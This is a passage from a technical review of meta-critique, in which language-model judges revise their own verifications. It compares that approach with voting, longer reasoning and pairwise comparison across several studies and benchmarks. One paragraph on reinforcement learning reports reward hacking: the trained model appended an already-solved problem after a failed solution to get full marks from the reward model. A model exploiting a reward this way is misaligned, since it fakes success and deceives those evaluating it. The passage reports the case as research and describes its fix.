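Another way to limit damage is to revise only when the first judgment seems doubtful. *The Calibration Floor* adds such a filter to the formula. If the filter sends 60% of the wrong judgments and 20% of the right ones to revision, and the repair and damage rates among those judgments are the same as before, the repair rate needed to break even falls to a third of its previous value. At 90% accuracy and a 5% damage rate, that is a drop from 45% to 15%. But the filter also leaves 40% of the wrong judgments with no chance of repair.

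Zhang tested filters that used information from the first response, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the filter selected raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and using the filter eliminated the whole gain. Zhang calls these filter results exploratory because it cannot be confirmed from the records that the training and test data were fully separate. Meta-critique always performs the merge, with no filter, so it relies on the model to leave sound judgments unchanged.

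### Why judging a critique might be easier

So far, we have taken the repair and damage rates as given. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues suggest why a second look might have good rates. They start from the common view that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Since a critique also has to be produced, they argue that checking it should be easier than writing it. The same reasoning would apply to a critique of that critique, and so on.

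They give the example of a difficult proof, which is hard to review directly. But a reviewer who starts from someone else's critique already knows which steps matter most. They also compare the process to a company in which managers assess their subordinates' evaluations instead of going through every detail. In meta-critique, the first verification is a critique of the solution, and the second call produces a critique of that critique.

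The argument depends on the critique pointing to the right places, which is a reasonable assumption for false alarms. If a verification marks a step as wrong, the next reader has a specific claim to test. A missed error leaves no such claim. If a verification accepts all ten steps of a solution and one is wrong, the next reader has to search all ten for the error, which may be nearly as much work as checking the solution from the beginning. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect meta-critique to remove false alarms than to find missed errors.

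A model can also be better or worse at critiquing answers than at producing them. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), which summarizes experiments by Saunders and colleagues, reports that larger models improved more at writing critiques than at writing summaries. This does not show whether they would be even better at judging critiques.

### Experiments with people

Wen and colleagues tested the hypothesis with 32 people who had bachelor's degrees, most of whom had worked full-time in data annotation, on five tasks of 64 multiple-choice questions each. At the first stage, people answered a question and explained their reasoning. At the second, other participants critiqued two answers to the same question by comparing them, then gave their own answer. At the third, participants also read two of these critiques before answering. People worked at all three stages,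 with a limit of 20 minutes per question at each stage.

A person at the third stage benefits from the work of four others, so Wen and colleagues compared the results with majority votes that took about the same total effort. They counted each answer or critique as one unit. Including the earlier work it builds on, a critique takes three units and a critique of critiques takes five. They therefore compared a critique of critiques with a vote among five first answers, and they used the same unit count for the comparison with a vote among critiques.

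| Task | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote over answers | Vote over critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% | 84.9% |

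Accuracy rose at each stage in every task. People also became more confident and usually needed no more time, despite having more to read. In the Chinese reading task, the average time fell from 17.8 minutes for an answer to 10.3 minutes for a critique of critiques.

The advantage over voting is much smaller. In four of the five tasks, the critique of critiques led the better of the two votes by no more than about one question out of 64, or 1.6 percentage points, with a tie in Chinese reading. In mathematics it led by four points, or between two and three questions. A further stage, tested on two tasks, raised accuracy to 93.8% in mathematics and 67.2% in English reading, compared with 91.2% and 63.3% for the best votes of similar effort. The results consistently favour critique, but with so few questions they are weak evidence that it beats voting.

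Comparing pairs may also explain much of the improvement. If two people each have a 66.3% chance of solving a mathematics problem and their errors are independent, at least one of them is right 89% of the time. Someone who could always recognise the better answer would score 89% without solving any problems. When two answers differ, at least one must be wrong. Meta-critique starts from a single verification, so the model can't choose between verdicts or use a disagreement to detect an error.

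Wen and colleagues then had people judge models' answers and critiques on harder questions. People who solved the mathematics problems on their own were right 43.8% of the time, and the model Qwen2.5-72B was right 63.3% of the time. People who critiqued pairs of the model's answers reached 68.8%. When they also read the model's critiques of its answers, they reached 70.3%, but with one more level of critique, accuracy fell to 65.6%. Most of the benefit came from seeing the model's answers, and the extra levels added little or nothing.

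### Experiments with models

The results were weaker when models judged other models' answers or their own. Wen and colleagues ran the same stages with Gemma2 9B and Qwen2.5-14B on questions that the models usually found difficult but sometimes got right. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gemma improved from 22.3% to 33.0% with the first critique, then fell to 32.3% and 31.8% at the next two levels. Qwen rose only from 34.7% to 36.8% over all three levels. On BoolQ, both models ended within about two points of where they had started.

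Wen and colleagues suggest that current models may not be good enough at critique, especially at identifying critical errors, probably because their training data contains few critiques. This is a poor sign for meta-critique, where the model has to work out for itself when its first verification is wrong.

In another experiment, Wen and colleagues tested critiques as training data. One model wrote answers and critiques of its own work, and a second model made the final judgment. The team used these judgments to train a reward model that picked the best of several mathematical solutions. More levels of self-critique generally helped when the second model was smaller than the first. A larger second model did better by critiquing the answers directly, and the weaker model's self-critiques may have misled it. The experiment measured the trained reward model's performance, so the results do not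 show directly how accurate the critiques were.

There appears to be no direct replication with newer models. The closest recent evidence comes from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, in which judges read a stronger model's solutions to coding or logic problems, along with a critic's arguments. Some judges did not improve. They either summarised the critic's reasoning without engaging with it, or were already about as good as the critic at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In meta-critique, the same model writes the verification, the critique and the merge, so any improvement has to come from the additional reasoning rather than from a stronger critic.

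## Results compared with a single pass

The main comparison between meta-critique and single-pass judging comes from Rahman and colleagues. It is indirect because they scored process reward models (PRMs) trained on the verifications instead of scoring the verifications themselves.

### The ScalePRM experiment

Rahman and colleagues took 8,000 mathematics problems of mixed difficulty from a public collection. Qwen2.5-14B wrote eight solutions to each problem, or 64,000 in all, and Qwen3-32B verified them.

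For the single-pass data, Qwen3-32B wrote one verification of each solution. For meta-critique, it then critiqued that verification and merged the critique with it. For voting, it wrote 16 independent verifications of each solution. Verdict voting takes the majority verdict and randomly picks one verification that reached it. Step voting takes the majority label for each step and randomly picks a verification whose labels all match the majority labels. A combined method applied meta-critique to the verification that verdict voting picked. In the last method, the model saw the correct final answer and wrote one verification.

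About 63,000 verifications from each method remained after filtering. Rahman and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-14B on each set in two output formats, one in which the PRM writes only the step labels and the verdict, and another in which it also explains its reasoning before each label. The table gives each PRM's F1 on ProcessBench, averaged over the four problem sets.

| Source of the training data | Labels only | Labels with reasoning |
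|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Meta-critique | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Verdict voting | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Verdict voting, then meta-critique | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Step voting | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Single pass with the reference answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Meta-critique beat a single pass by 1.9 points with labels only and by 2.3 with reasoning. Most of the improvement came from training on the larger model's verifications, even without meta-critique. Qwen2.5-14B scored 52.2 before this training, and the single-pass data added 11.7 points in the labels-only format.

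Step voting scored 1.7 points higher than meta-critique in the labels-only format and 3.6 points higher in the format with reasoning, although it also used more computation per solution.

A verifier given the correct answer did not produce the best data. Rahman and colleagues think the answer makes the verifier focus on the outcome, so it accepts flawed steps in solutions that end correctly and rejects sound steps in solutions that end wrongly. Even so, PRMs trained on its verifications scored 0.6 and 1.1 points higher than those trained on meta-critique.

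Adding meta-critique to verdict voting raised the score by 0.3 points with labels only and lowered it by 1.3 with reasoning. The labels-only format leaves out the analyses, so the first result suggests that the revised labels were about as useful as the ones voting had picked. The loss with reasoning could mean that the rewritten analyses were harder to learn from, since the merge adds transitions and reflective phrases while voting leaves the chosen verification unchanged. Nobody has tested this explanation, and both differences are small enough to be chance.

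### Results on each problem set

The averages hide some large differences between the problem sets. This table shows how much F1 changed when Rahman and colleagues used meta-critique instead of a single pass, and when they added it to verdict voting.

| Problem set | Instead of a single pass, labels only | Instead of a single pass, with reasoning | Added to voting, labels only | Added to voting, with reasoning |
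|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +1.0 | +2.8 | +1.9 | +0.5 |
| MATH | +1.7 | +3.0 | +0.7 | −1.6 |
| OlympiadBench | +1.2 | +3.6 | −3.2 | −2.2 |
| Omni-MATH | +3.5 | −0.4 | +1.9 | −2.2 |

Meta-critique beat a single pass in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Omni-MATH with reasoning, where it scored 56.6 and a single pass scored 57.0. But with labels only, Omni-MATH had the largest gain of the four sets, which suggests that the verifier can criticise itself usefully on olympiad problems.

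Adding meta-critique to voting gave less favourable results. F1 fell on OlympiadBench in both formats, and with reasoning it rose only on the grade-school problems.

Rahman and colleagues give one score for each PRM, without margins of error. As a rough guide, an accuracy near 65% measured on 3,400 solutions has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and the error on a single problem set is larger. Another training run on the same data could also produce a different score. The seven gains over a single pass come from only two pairs of trained PRMs, so they are not independent results. A small benefit over a single pass seems likely, but the gain of 0.3 points over voting is too small to be good evidence of an improvement.

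### Missing measurements of the revised verdicts

These scores suggest that revised verifications make slightly better training data than first ones. They do not show how many revised verdicts were right. A PRM can learn a sensible rule from labels with scattered errors, but it tends to copy errors that follow a pattern. Its score also depends on how well it learns from the text. Rahman and colleagues report no repair or damage rates, so it is unclear whether meta-critique mostly corrected missed errors, removed false alarms or did both.

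The researchers annotated 75 solutions (788 steps) by hand, without seeing the verifier's labels. Single-pass labels agreed with the hand annotations on 76% of steps, and step-voting labels on 89%. The researchers did not report agreement for meta-critique.

The check shows that label quality and PRM scores are only loosely related. Step voting raised agreement by 13 points, but raised F1 by only 3.6 points with labels alone and 5.9 with reasoning. If meta-critique raised agreement and F1 in the same ratio, its labels would match the human ones on about 81% to 83% of steps. This is a guess from a single comparison, and meta-critique may not follow the same pattern.

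Even if the 82% figure were reliable, it would not determine the repair and damage rates. Meta-critique could get from 76% to 82% by repairing a quarter of the wrong labels and damaging none of the right ones, or by repairing 57% of the wrong labels and damaging 10% of the right ones.

A direct measurement would take little extra work, since the human labels for 788 steps could be used to score both the first and the revised verifications. Rahman and colleagues also had the correct final answers to the problems, which one of their methods used. Comparing the verdicts with these answers would give only rough rates, but for many more solutions.

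It is also unclear how much the result depends on the verifier. When Rahman and colleagues replaced Qwen3-32B with the smaller Qwen2.5-14B, single-pass data gave an F1 of 61.8 and step voting gave 65.1. They report no meta-critique result for this verifier, so the experiment does not show whether a weaker model critiques its own verifications well enough to benefit. All the PRMs were built on a model without special training in long reasoning, and all the problems were mathematical.

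### Reinforcement learning with step-voting data

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman and colleagues used a PRM's verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and receives rewards for good solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,000 problems, with 16 attempts at each. The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.5% to 47.4% with the PRM that writes out its reasoning, and to 43.9% when the reward came from checking its final answers against the correct ones.

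Both PRMs in these experiments were trained on step-voting data, so the gains support training on verifications selected by vote and are not evidence for meta-critique.

The ProcessBench scores also can't predict how well a PRM trained on meta-critique would perform as a reward. Among the PRMs trained on step voting, the labels-only version had a higher F1 than the version with reasoning (67.5 against 65.7), but the model it rewarded had a lower average score (44.1% against 47.4%).

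A PRM used as a reward also has to resist exploitation, which ProcessBench does not test. In early runs, the model learned to follow a failed solution with an unrelated problem it had already solved. The PRM judged the added problem and gave full marks. Rahman and colleagues prevented this by withholding the reward from any response with more than one answer or text after the answer.

### Few direct tests of revised judgments

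Tests that score the same judge's verdicts before and after revision appear to be rare. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026), a survey of methods in which a language model assesses existing judgments, describes the research as sparse.

Much of the work in the survey selects judgments, combines them, or uses them for training, without asking a judge to correct itself. In a system by Li and colleagues, for example, several models score a judgment and discard it if the score is too low. Silva and colleagues report that this raised precision by more than 15% on JudgeBench, a benchmark for judges. Discarding doubtful judgments can raise precision without correcting any of them, so the result does not show that revising a judgment would improve it.

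No published test in mathematics appears to compare step labels before and after meta-critique and give both repair and damage rates. The same seems true of code review. Neither the CriticGPT work nor *Self-Refine* measured whether a model's second verdict on the same code was more accurate than its first.

### Preference judging

The clearest before-and-after results come from preference judging, where a model reads two responses to the same request and decides which is better. In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to give a first verdict in a single token, reconsider it in writing and then give a final verdict. They also tested a version that reconsiders only when the first verdict is uncertain, as measured by how close the probabilities of the two possible verdicts are.

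| Benchmark | First verdict | Always reconsidering | Reconsidering when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.5% | 92.8% | 92.4% |
| RM-Bench | 74.8% | 84.2% | 81.9% |
| JudgeBench | 65.2% | 71.6% | 69.1% |

Reconsidering every verdict reduced the number of wrong ones by about 24% on RewardBench, 37% on RM-Bench and 18% on JudgeBench. These reductions are net of any right verdicts that became wrong.

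The gains are probably larger than a second pass would add to a full verification. Unlike in meta-critique, the model gave its first verdict without writing any reasoning, so the improvement combines the benefit of reasoning with the benefit of reconsidering. A closer test would have the model reason before both verdicts.

Training also helped the judge to revise. Zhu and colleagues used each pair of responses twice, once with the first verdict set to A and once with it set to B. One of these first verdicts was always wrong, and they rewarded the model only for its final verdict, so a model that always repeated its first verdict would be wrong half the time. Qwen3-32B wrote critiques for *ScalePRM* with only a prompt to guide it, so it might overturn its own judgments less readily or less accurately.

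Reconsidering every verdict gave better results than reconsidering only the uncertain ones. Some of the judge's confident verdicts were therefore wrong, and reconsidering them did more good than harm. Zhang found the opposite with Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ. Training the judge to revise may explain the difference, but the two experiments also used different models and tasks.

*ReflectRM* (2026) gives an example of a second stage correcting a preference judgment. A user asked for a short response, and one of the two candidates ended with a follow-up question. The model wrote eight judgments and chose a confident one as a reference point. In that judgment, it labelled the follow-up question unnecessary and picked the wrong response. When the model compared the quality of its judgments, it rated another higher for considering the request more fully, and changed to the right verdict. This example doesn't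 show how often such corrections happen.

### Medicine, science and law

In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) tested models outside mathematics and preference judging, on 1,989 yes-or-no questions based on short excerpts. The questions covered findings in medical abstracts, scientific claims and statements about contracts. The claims and the statements resemble verification, since the model has to judge whether someone else's sentence is supported.

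After each answer, the model received a neutral request to reconsider the question carefully. The table shows the results, with the change in accuracy calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Initial accuracy | Repair rate | Damage rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87.0% | 7.7% | 2.8% | −1.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 5.2% | 5.7% | −4.1 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 9.4% | 5.1% | −3.6 points |
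| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 39.2% | 7.8% | +0.2 points |
| Mistral-7B | 87.7% | 16.7% | 2.7% | −0.3 points |

Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly more likely to change a right answer than a wrong one, so its revisions were no better than changing answers at random. The other four models were better at choosing which answers to change, but because initial accuracy was so high, only Llama was more accurate after revising than after a single pass, and the gain was small.

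Tang and Lin also tested four newer models on 250 questions, using slightly different prompts. GPT-5.6-terra corrected 6 of its 27 wrong answers but changed 8 of its 223 right answers to wrong ones. The corresponding counts were 4 and 3 for Claude Opus 4.8, 2 and 2 for Grok 4.5, and 2 and 5 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. These numbers are too small to rank the models, but none of the four changed many answers or gained more than one correct answer overall.

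The second answer was often stricter, with seven of the nine models changing a higher share of their Yes answers than of their No answers. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, reversed 9.2% of its Yes answers but only 0.7% of its No answers. If a verifier behaved the same way, revision would catch some missed errors but also add false alarms.

This test probably understates what meta-critique could do. The prompt included the model's first answer but not its explanation. The model also had to give its second answer before explaining it, so it had no written critique to work from. In Lee's experiments with Qwen3-4B, models repaired far more answers when they could reason before answering.

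### Reconsidering with and without new information

The judge in *ReflectRM* could compare several judgments, while the models in Tang and Lin's test had only their own answer and the excerpt. A further result from *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* suggests that this difference matters. Qwen2.5-14B read two earlier answers to a question, critiqued them and gave its own:

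| Earlier answers | Accuracy after the critique |
|---|---|
| Both right | 98.4% |
| One right, one wrong | 55.5% |
| Both wrong | 1.1% |

When both answers were wrong, the model almost never found the right one. Gemma2 9B did so 13.6% of the time, but it kept the right answer in only 64.3% of cases where both were right. Meta-critique may have similar trouble with missed errors, since there is no second verification to disagree with the first. The comparison is imperfect because the model was answering questions rather than giving a verdict, which has only two possible values.

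A judge can solve a problem before judging a response to it, which gives the judge an answer that may disagree with the response. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having 11 models each answer a question and then use their own answer as a reference when judging another model's response. This resembles the critique prompt's option to recheck a step by a different method, though it is not revision.

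Without a reference, all 11 judges were too lenient. On MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects, the share of responses they accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. Using their own answers as references helped only the judges that answered more than half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to vary between datasets.

Using the judge's own answer as a reference also tied the quality of its verdicts more closely to its ability to solve the problem. With ordinary judging, the correlation between solving a question and judging a response to it was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, after adjusting for whether the response was correct. With the reference, it exceeded 0.5 in 22. A correct reference gives the judge good reason to overturn a lenient verdict, but a wrong one may lead it to reject a correct solution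 that does not match.

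## Critique compared with voting and longer reasoning

Meta-critique uses more computation than a single pass, so part of its benefit may come from the extra computation rather than the critique. One could instead use the same computation to run several independent verifications and take a vote, or to run one verification with longer reasoning.

### Counting the cost

In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, meta-critique used 3 calls per solution, step voting used 16, and the two combined used 18. Step voting produced better training data than meta-critique, but it used more than five times as many calls.

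The number of calls understates how much computation critique uses, because each later prompt contains the earlier text. Suppose that the problem and solution together are 1,000 tokens long, that each text the model writes is also 1,000 tokens long, and that the instructions are short enough to ignore.

| Call | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Critique | 2,000 | 1,000 |
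| Merge | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 6,000 | 3,000 |

A model running three independent verifications would also write 3,000 tokens but would read only 3,000. Meta-critique costs as much as four and a half verifications if reading and writing cost the same per token, and as much as three and a half if writing costs five times as much.

Counting input tokens as well as output tokens can change a comparison a lot. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a verifier used about 71,600 input tokens and 44,800 output tokens per problem, while one attempt at solving the problem used 800 and 5,300. The verifier therefore used as many tokens as about 8 attempts if only output is counted, or about 19 if input is included.

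Meta-critique also takes longer than its total compute suggests, because each call must finish before the next can start, whereas sixteen independent verifications can run at the same time.

When the goal is to produce training data, the same number of calls could also cover more solutions. Sixteen verifications for each of 64,000 solutions take about a million calls, enough to apply meta-critique to about 340,000 solutions. Rahman and colleagues trained on about the same number of verifications from every method, so their results don't show whether a larger set of slightly worse labels would have been more useful.

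### Three votes or one critique

A fairer comparison gives voting three calls as well. Suppose three judges each label a step correctly 76% of the time, the rate at which single-pass labels matched the human ones in *ScalePRM*, and make their errors independently. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.76³ + 3 × 0.76² × 0.24 = 0.439 + 0.416 = 85.5%

Meta-critique also starts with 76% of labels correct. With a damage rate of 5%, 72.2% of the labels start right and stay right, so repairs must add 13.3 percentage points to reach 85.5%. That requires repairing about 55% of the 24% of labels that start wrong. By the break-even condition, beating a single pass requires a repair rate of only about 16%. Most repair rates measured for revised answers are below 55%.

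This calculation favours voting because it assumes the judges make errors independently. Sixteen independent judges with 76% accuracy would reach about 98%, even if every tie counted as an error. Step voting with sixteen verifications agreed with the human labels on only 89% of steps, which is about what three to five independent judges would achieve.

How much voting helps a verifier with an average accuracy of 76% depends on how its errors are spread across steps. If it has a 76% chance of being right on every step, voting removes nearly all its errors. If it is always right on 76% of steps and always wrong on the rest, voting changes nothing. A real verifier probably falls in between, with random arithmetic slips that voting can correct and misunderstandings that recur in every sample.

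As a simple, rough model of the effect, suppose the judges all give the same label on some share of steps, with 76% accuracy, and err independently on the rest. If that share is about 40%, sixteen votes reach 89% accuracy and three votes reach only about 82%. Meta-critique then needs a repair rate of about 40% to match three votes, which is much easier to reach than 55% but still far above the break-even rate against a single pass.

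### Noise in the labels and the selection

Some of the gap between 98% and 89% may come from mistakes in the human labels rather than shared errors. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that human graders were right about 90.4% of the time on a large collection of proofs. They considered the collection too noisy for testing strong graders, since a majority vote over eight judgments from gpt-oss-120B already reached 87.7%.

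If the human step labels in *ScalePRM* had the same error rate, an observed agreement of 76% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 82%. The majority of sixteen independent votes would then almost always be right, but would still agree with the human labels on only about 90% of steps. Label noise of this size could explain the whole gap. The noise is probably smaller, since judging single steps in problems of mixed difficulty should be easier than grading competition proofs. With labels for only 75 solutions, it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from each cause.

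Choosing the final verification at random adds more noise. With verdict voting, the chosen verification can have the right verdict but wrong step labels. The random choice affects only the written analysis when step voting is used. That analysis can still reach the right label for a bad reason, which matters for PRMs that learn from the analyses.

### Shared errors among judges

Other experiments measure shared errors more directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

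n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. However many judges join the panel, this number cannot exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6, if the correlation stays the same.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on less than one question. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

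Larger panels do little better. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6. Errors by that study's judges correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so using a different model reduced shared errors more than using a different prompt.

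None of these panels checked mathematical steps, and some of the questions had no clear answer, so the exact correlations may not carry over. But the results count against both methods in *ScalePRM*, because Qwen3-32B produced all sixteen votes and the critique. The critique prompt at least asks for a different way of checking a step, while repeated samples use the same prompt.

### Longer reasoning

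Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before they answer, and some let the user choose how much effort to spend on it. Pandit and colleagues tested three levels of effort on Hard2Verify's step-labelling task. The table shows the F1 scores at the lowest and highest levels.

| Verifier | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 59.7 | 70.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.5 | 74.6 |

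GPT-5 also improved, scoring 85.8 at high effort. This was a relative gain of 12.3% over low effort, which implies a low-effort score of about 76.

Pandit and colleagues then tried to reach gpt-oss-20B's high-effort score by voting among low-effort judgments. They sampled 32 verifications of each solution, drew between 4 and 16 of them at random, and took the majority label for each step. They repeated this ten times for each number of votes. The score barely changed, even with 16 votes.

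Their explanation is that step-by-step verification is sequential, so more time to think about each step helps more than several rushed judgments. This is plausible, but the arithmetic of majority voting may be enough to explain the result. A majority of 15 attempts catches an error 95% of the time if each attempt has a 70% chance of catching it, but only 5% of the time if each has a 30% chance. Voting makes a verifier more consistent, including in its mistakes. Weak verifiers on Hard2Verify accept nearly every step, so a vote among them would probably accept the same steps. Longer reasoning, by contrast, can raise the chance that a single attempt catches the error.

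The rare catches are still useful if one vote is enough to flag an error. If eight independent attempts each have a 30% chance of catching an error, at least one catches it 94% of the time. Barkallah and colleagues pooled votes this way to catch most of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify. But pooling also collects every false alarm.

### Why voting helps in some experiments

Voting worked better in *DeepCritic*. Yang and colleagues sampled eight judgments for each solution and took the most common one. This raised the average F1 over six test sets from 67.1 to 70.5 for their own 7-billion-parameter critic, and from 63.4 to 69.9 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model of the same size. Rahman and colleagues also got their best results from voting.

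Reasoning alone cannot explain why these results differ from those on Hard2Verify, because the DeepSeek model reasons at length and still gained more from voting than the specialised critic did. But gpt-oss-20B voted at its lowest level of effort, while the models in *DeepCritic* could write up to 32,000 tokens per judgment. Voting may do little unless each judgment is long enough to find the error.

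Task difficulty probably matters as well. Yang and colleagues mostly used easier problems than those in Hard2Verify, and the solutions came mostly from weaker models, whose mistakes are easier to spot. A majority vote helps when a verifier is right in most of its attempts, which is more likely on easier material.

The votes also chose between different kinds of answers. In *DeepCritic*, each judgment identified the first wrong step or reported that there was none. Wrong judgments could be split among several steps, so the right one could win with less than half the votes. On Hard2Verify, each label had only two possible values, so the right one needed a majority. This difference can't be the whole explanation, however, because step voting in *ScalePRM* also used two values and improved the labels.

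All these differences affect how often a verifier repeats a mistake. A useful experiment would be to vote among high-effort judgments on Hard2Verify and measure the correlation between their errors. If voting helped, rushed judgments probably caused the earlier failure; otherwise, the difficulty of the problems would be a better explanation.

### Whether long reasoning already contains the critique

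A reasoning model may already do much of what meta-critique involves. In its train of thought, it often checks a result by another method, doubts an earlier conclusion and corrects it before giving the final answer. The merge prompt in *ScalePRM* includes an instruction to produce text that reads this way.

The scores in *DeepCritic* suggest that this kind of reasoning helps a lot. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had an average F1 of 63.4 without training as a critic, while two ordinary Qwen models of the same size scored 34.1 and 20.0. A separate critique would probably add less to the DeepSeek model than to the others, since it has fewer easy mistakes to correct.

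An explicit critique could still help because the model rechecks every step against a list of common faults after it has given all its labels. In ordinary reasoning, it may check a suspicious step three times and never return to one it accepted early on. The drawback is that the model reads its finished verification during the critique, which could make it repeat the same judgment.

No published test appears to compare meta-critique with a single, longer verification by the same model using the same total number of tokens. Such a test could compare gpt-oss-20B at low effort, with a critique and a merge, against a single run at high effort.

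### Equal-cost tests on solutions

Researchers have run equal-compute tests on models that revise their own solutions. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 500 problems from MATH, giving it either a second call to check its answer or more tokens for its first attempt.

| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt, up to 4,096 tokens | 59.0% | 4,313 |
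| Always checking the short attempt | 75.5% | 8,125 |
| Checking only selected attempts | 76.3% | 7,104 |
| First attempt, up to 8,192 tokens | 76.0% | 5,124 |

The longer first attempt was about as accurate as either form of checking and used far fewer tokens. Many of the short attempts had failed because they ran out of tokens. On grade-school problems, where nearly all attempts finished, checking every attempt lowered accuracy among the finished ones from 95.7% to 94.6%.

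Dip and colleagues also tried a prompt closer to meta-critique. It tells the model to find the earliest error in a solution and recompute from there. On 2,000 training problems, this repaired 59% of the wrong answers and damaged 1.8% of the right ones. These rates would beat three independent votes in the earlier calculation, but part of the repair rate probably comes from finishing incomplete attempts. A verification that stops before the last step might benefit in the same way, and a higher token limit could fix that problem with less compute.

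Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared self-critique with voting over answers at the same number of generated tokens. The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on two sets of 150 mathematics questions. Models that inspected their own work did worse than voting in all 18 comparisons, although some differences were small enough to be chance. At 7 billion parameters, *Self-Refine* and a version of another method that always reflects and retries were still 3.6 to 10.1 points behind voting. Counting input tokens as well would probably have widened the gap.

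One of Mirzaei's tests isolates the effect of self-judgment. The model wrote eight solutions, and the final answer was either the one it judged best or the most common one, chosen by majority vote. At 1.5 billion parameters, voting was better by 8.0 points on one set and 11.3 on the other. At 7 billion, the differences fell to 2.0 and 1.3 points and were no longer statistically significant.

These results favour voting, but they may overstate how well it would work for verdicts. Wrong answers to a mathematics question often differ, so the right answer can be the most common one even if most attempts fail. Wrong verdicts on the same solution are all identical, so voting fails when most verdicts are wrong. The models tested were also small, and larger ones may be better at critique.

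### Comparing in pairs

A model can also use the same computation to compare two solutions instead of judging each on its own. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, had models write several solutions to a problem and then rate them in pairs, from 1 to 10. A solution's score depends on how often it wins, and wins by a wide margin count more. The method first includes every solution in some comparisons, then uses the remaining calls on pairs with similar scores, where another comparison is most informative.

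With 16 solutions per problem, gpt-oss-20B reached 73.3% accuracy on a set of programming problems when it compared solutions in pairs, and 66.1% when it rated each one separately. Comparing pairs also did better when both methods used the same number of model calls. With 64 calls in total for writing and checking solutions, Qwen3-4B solved about 45% of programming problems when it compared pairs and about 33% when it rated solutions one at a time.

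Rating solutions separately often failed because too many got top marks. In one case, the model gave 10 out of 10 to twelve of the sixteen solutions, although only four were correct, and picked one that was too slow. Comparing the solutions directly exposed the difference in speed. Accuracy improved most over a single attempt on hard problems, rising from 40.2% to 63.9%. On easy problems, the model was already right 99.3% of the time.

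Processing several solutions together also helps trained verifiers. The verifier in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) does this, and its confidence scores were more reliable than those of comparable verifiers that scored each candidate alone. For proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues got the best results by combining separate judgments with a tournament. A knockout among 16 proofs takes 15 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 120.

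Comparison only ranks the candidates, so the winner may still be wrong. It could also be applied to verifications: a model could verify a solution twice, then compare the two verifications on the steps where they disagree. This takes at most three calls, the same as meta-critique. If both verifications are 76% accurate and their errors are independent, they are both right on 58% of steps and disagree on 36%. The comparison would have to pick the right label on 76% of those disagreements to match a majority vote of three verifications. If it always picked the right label, accuracy would reach 94%, but it could not correct an error that both verifications had missed.

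### Solving or checking

A system that looks for correct solutions also has to divide its computation between generating attempts and checking them. More attempts raise the chance that one is correct, and more checking raises the chance that the system recognises it. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) shows that the best division varies widely between problems, so a fixed number of checks wastes computation on some and is too few for others.

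Accuracy also depends on which steps the system checks. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026), verifying every intermediate step gave 45.0% accuracy on MATH problems with 64 verifier calls. Filtering out some of the candidate steps first and ranking the rest raised accuracy to 51.8% with 54 calls. This suggests that meta-critique might also do better if it critiqued only the doubtful steps.

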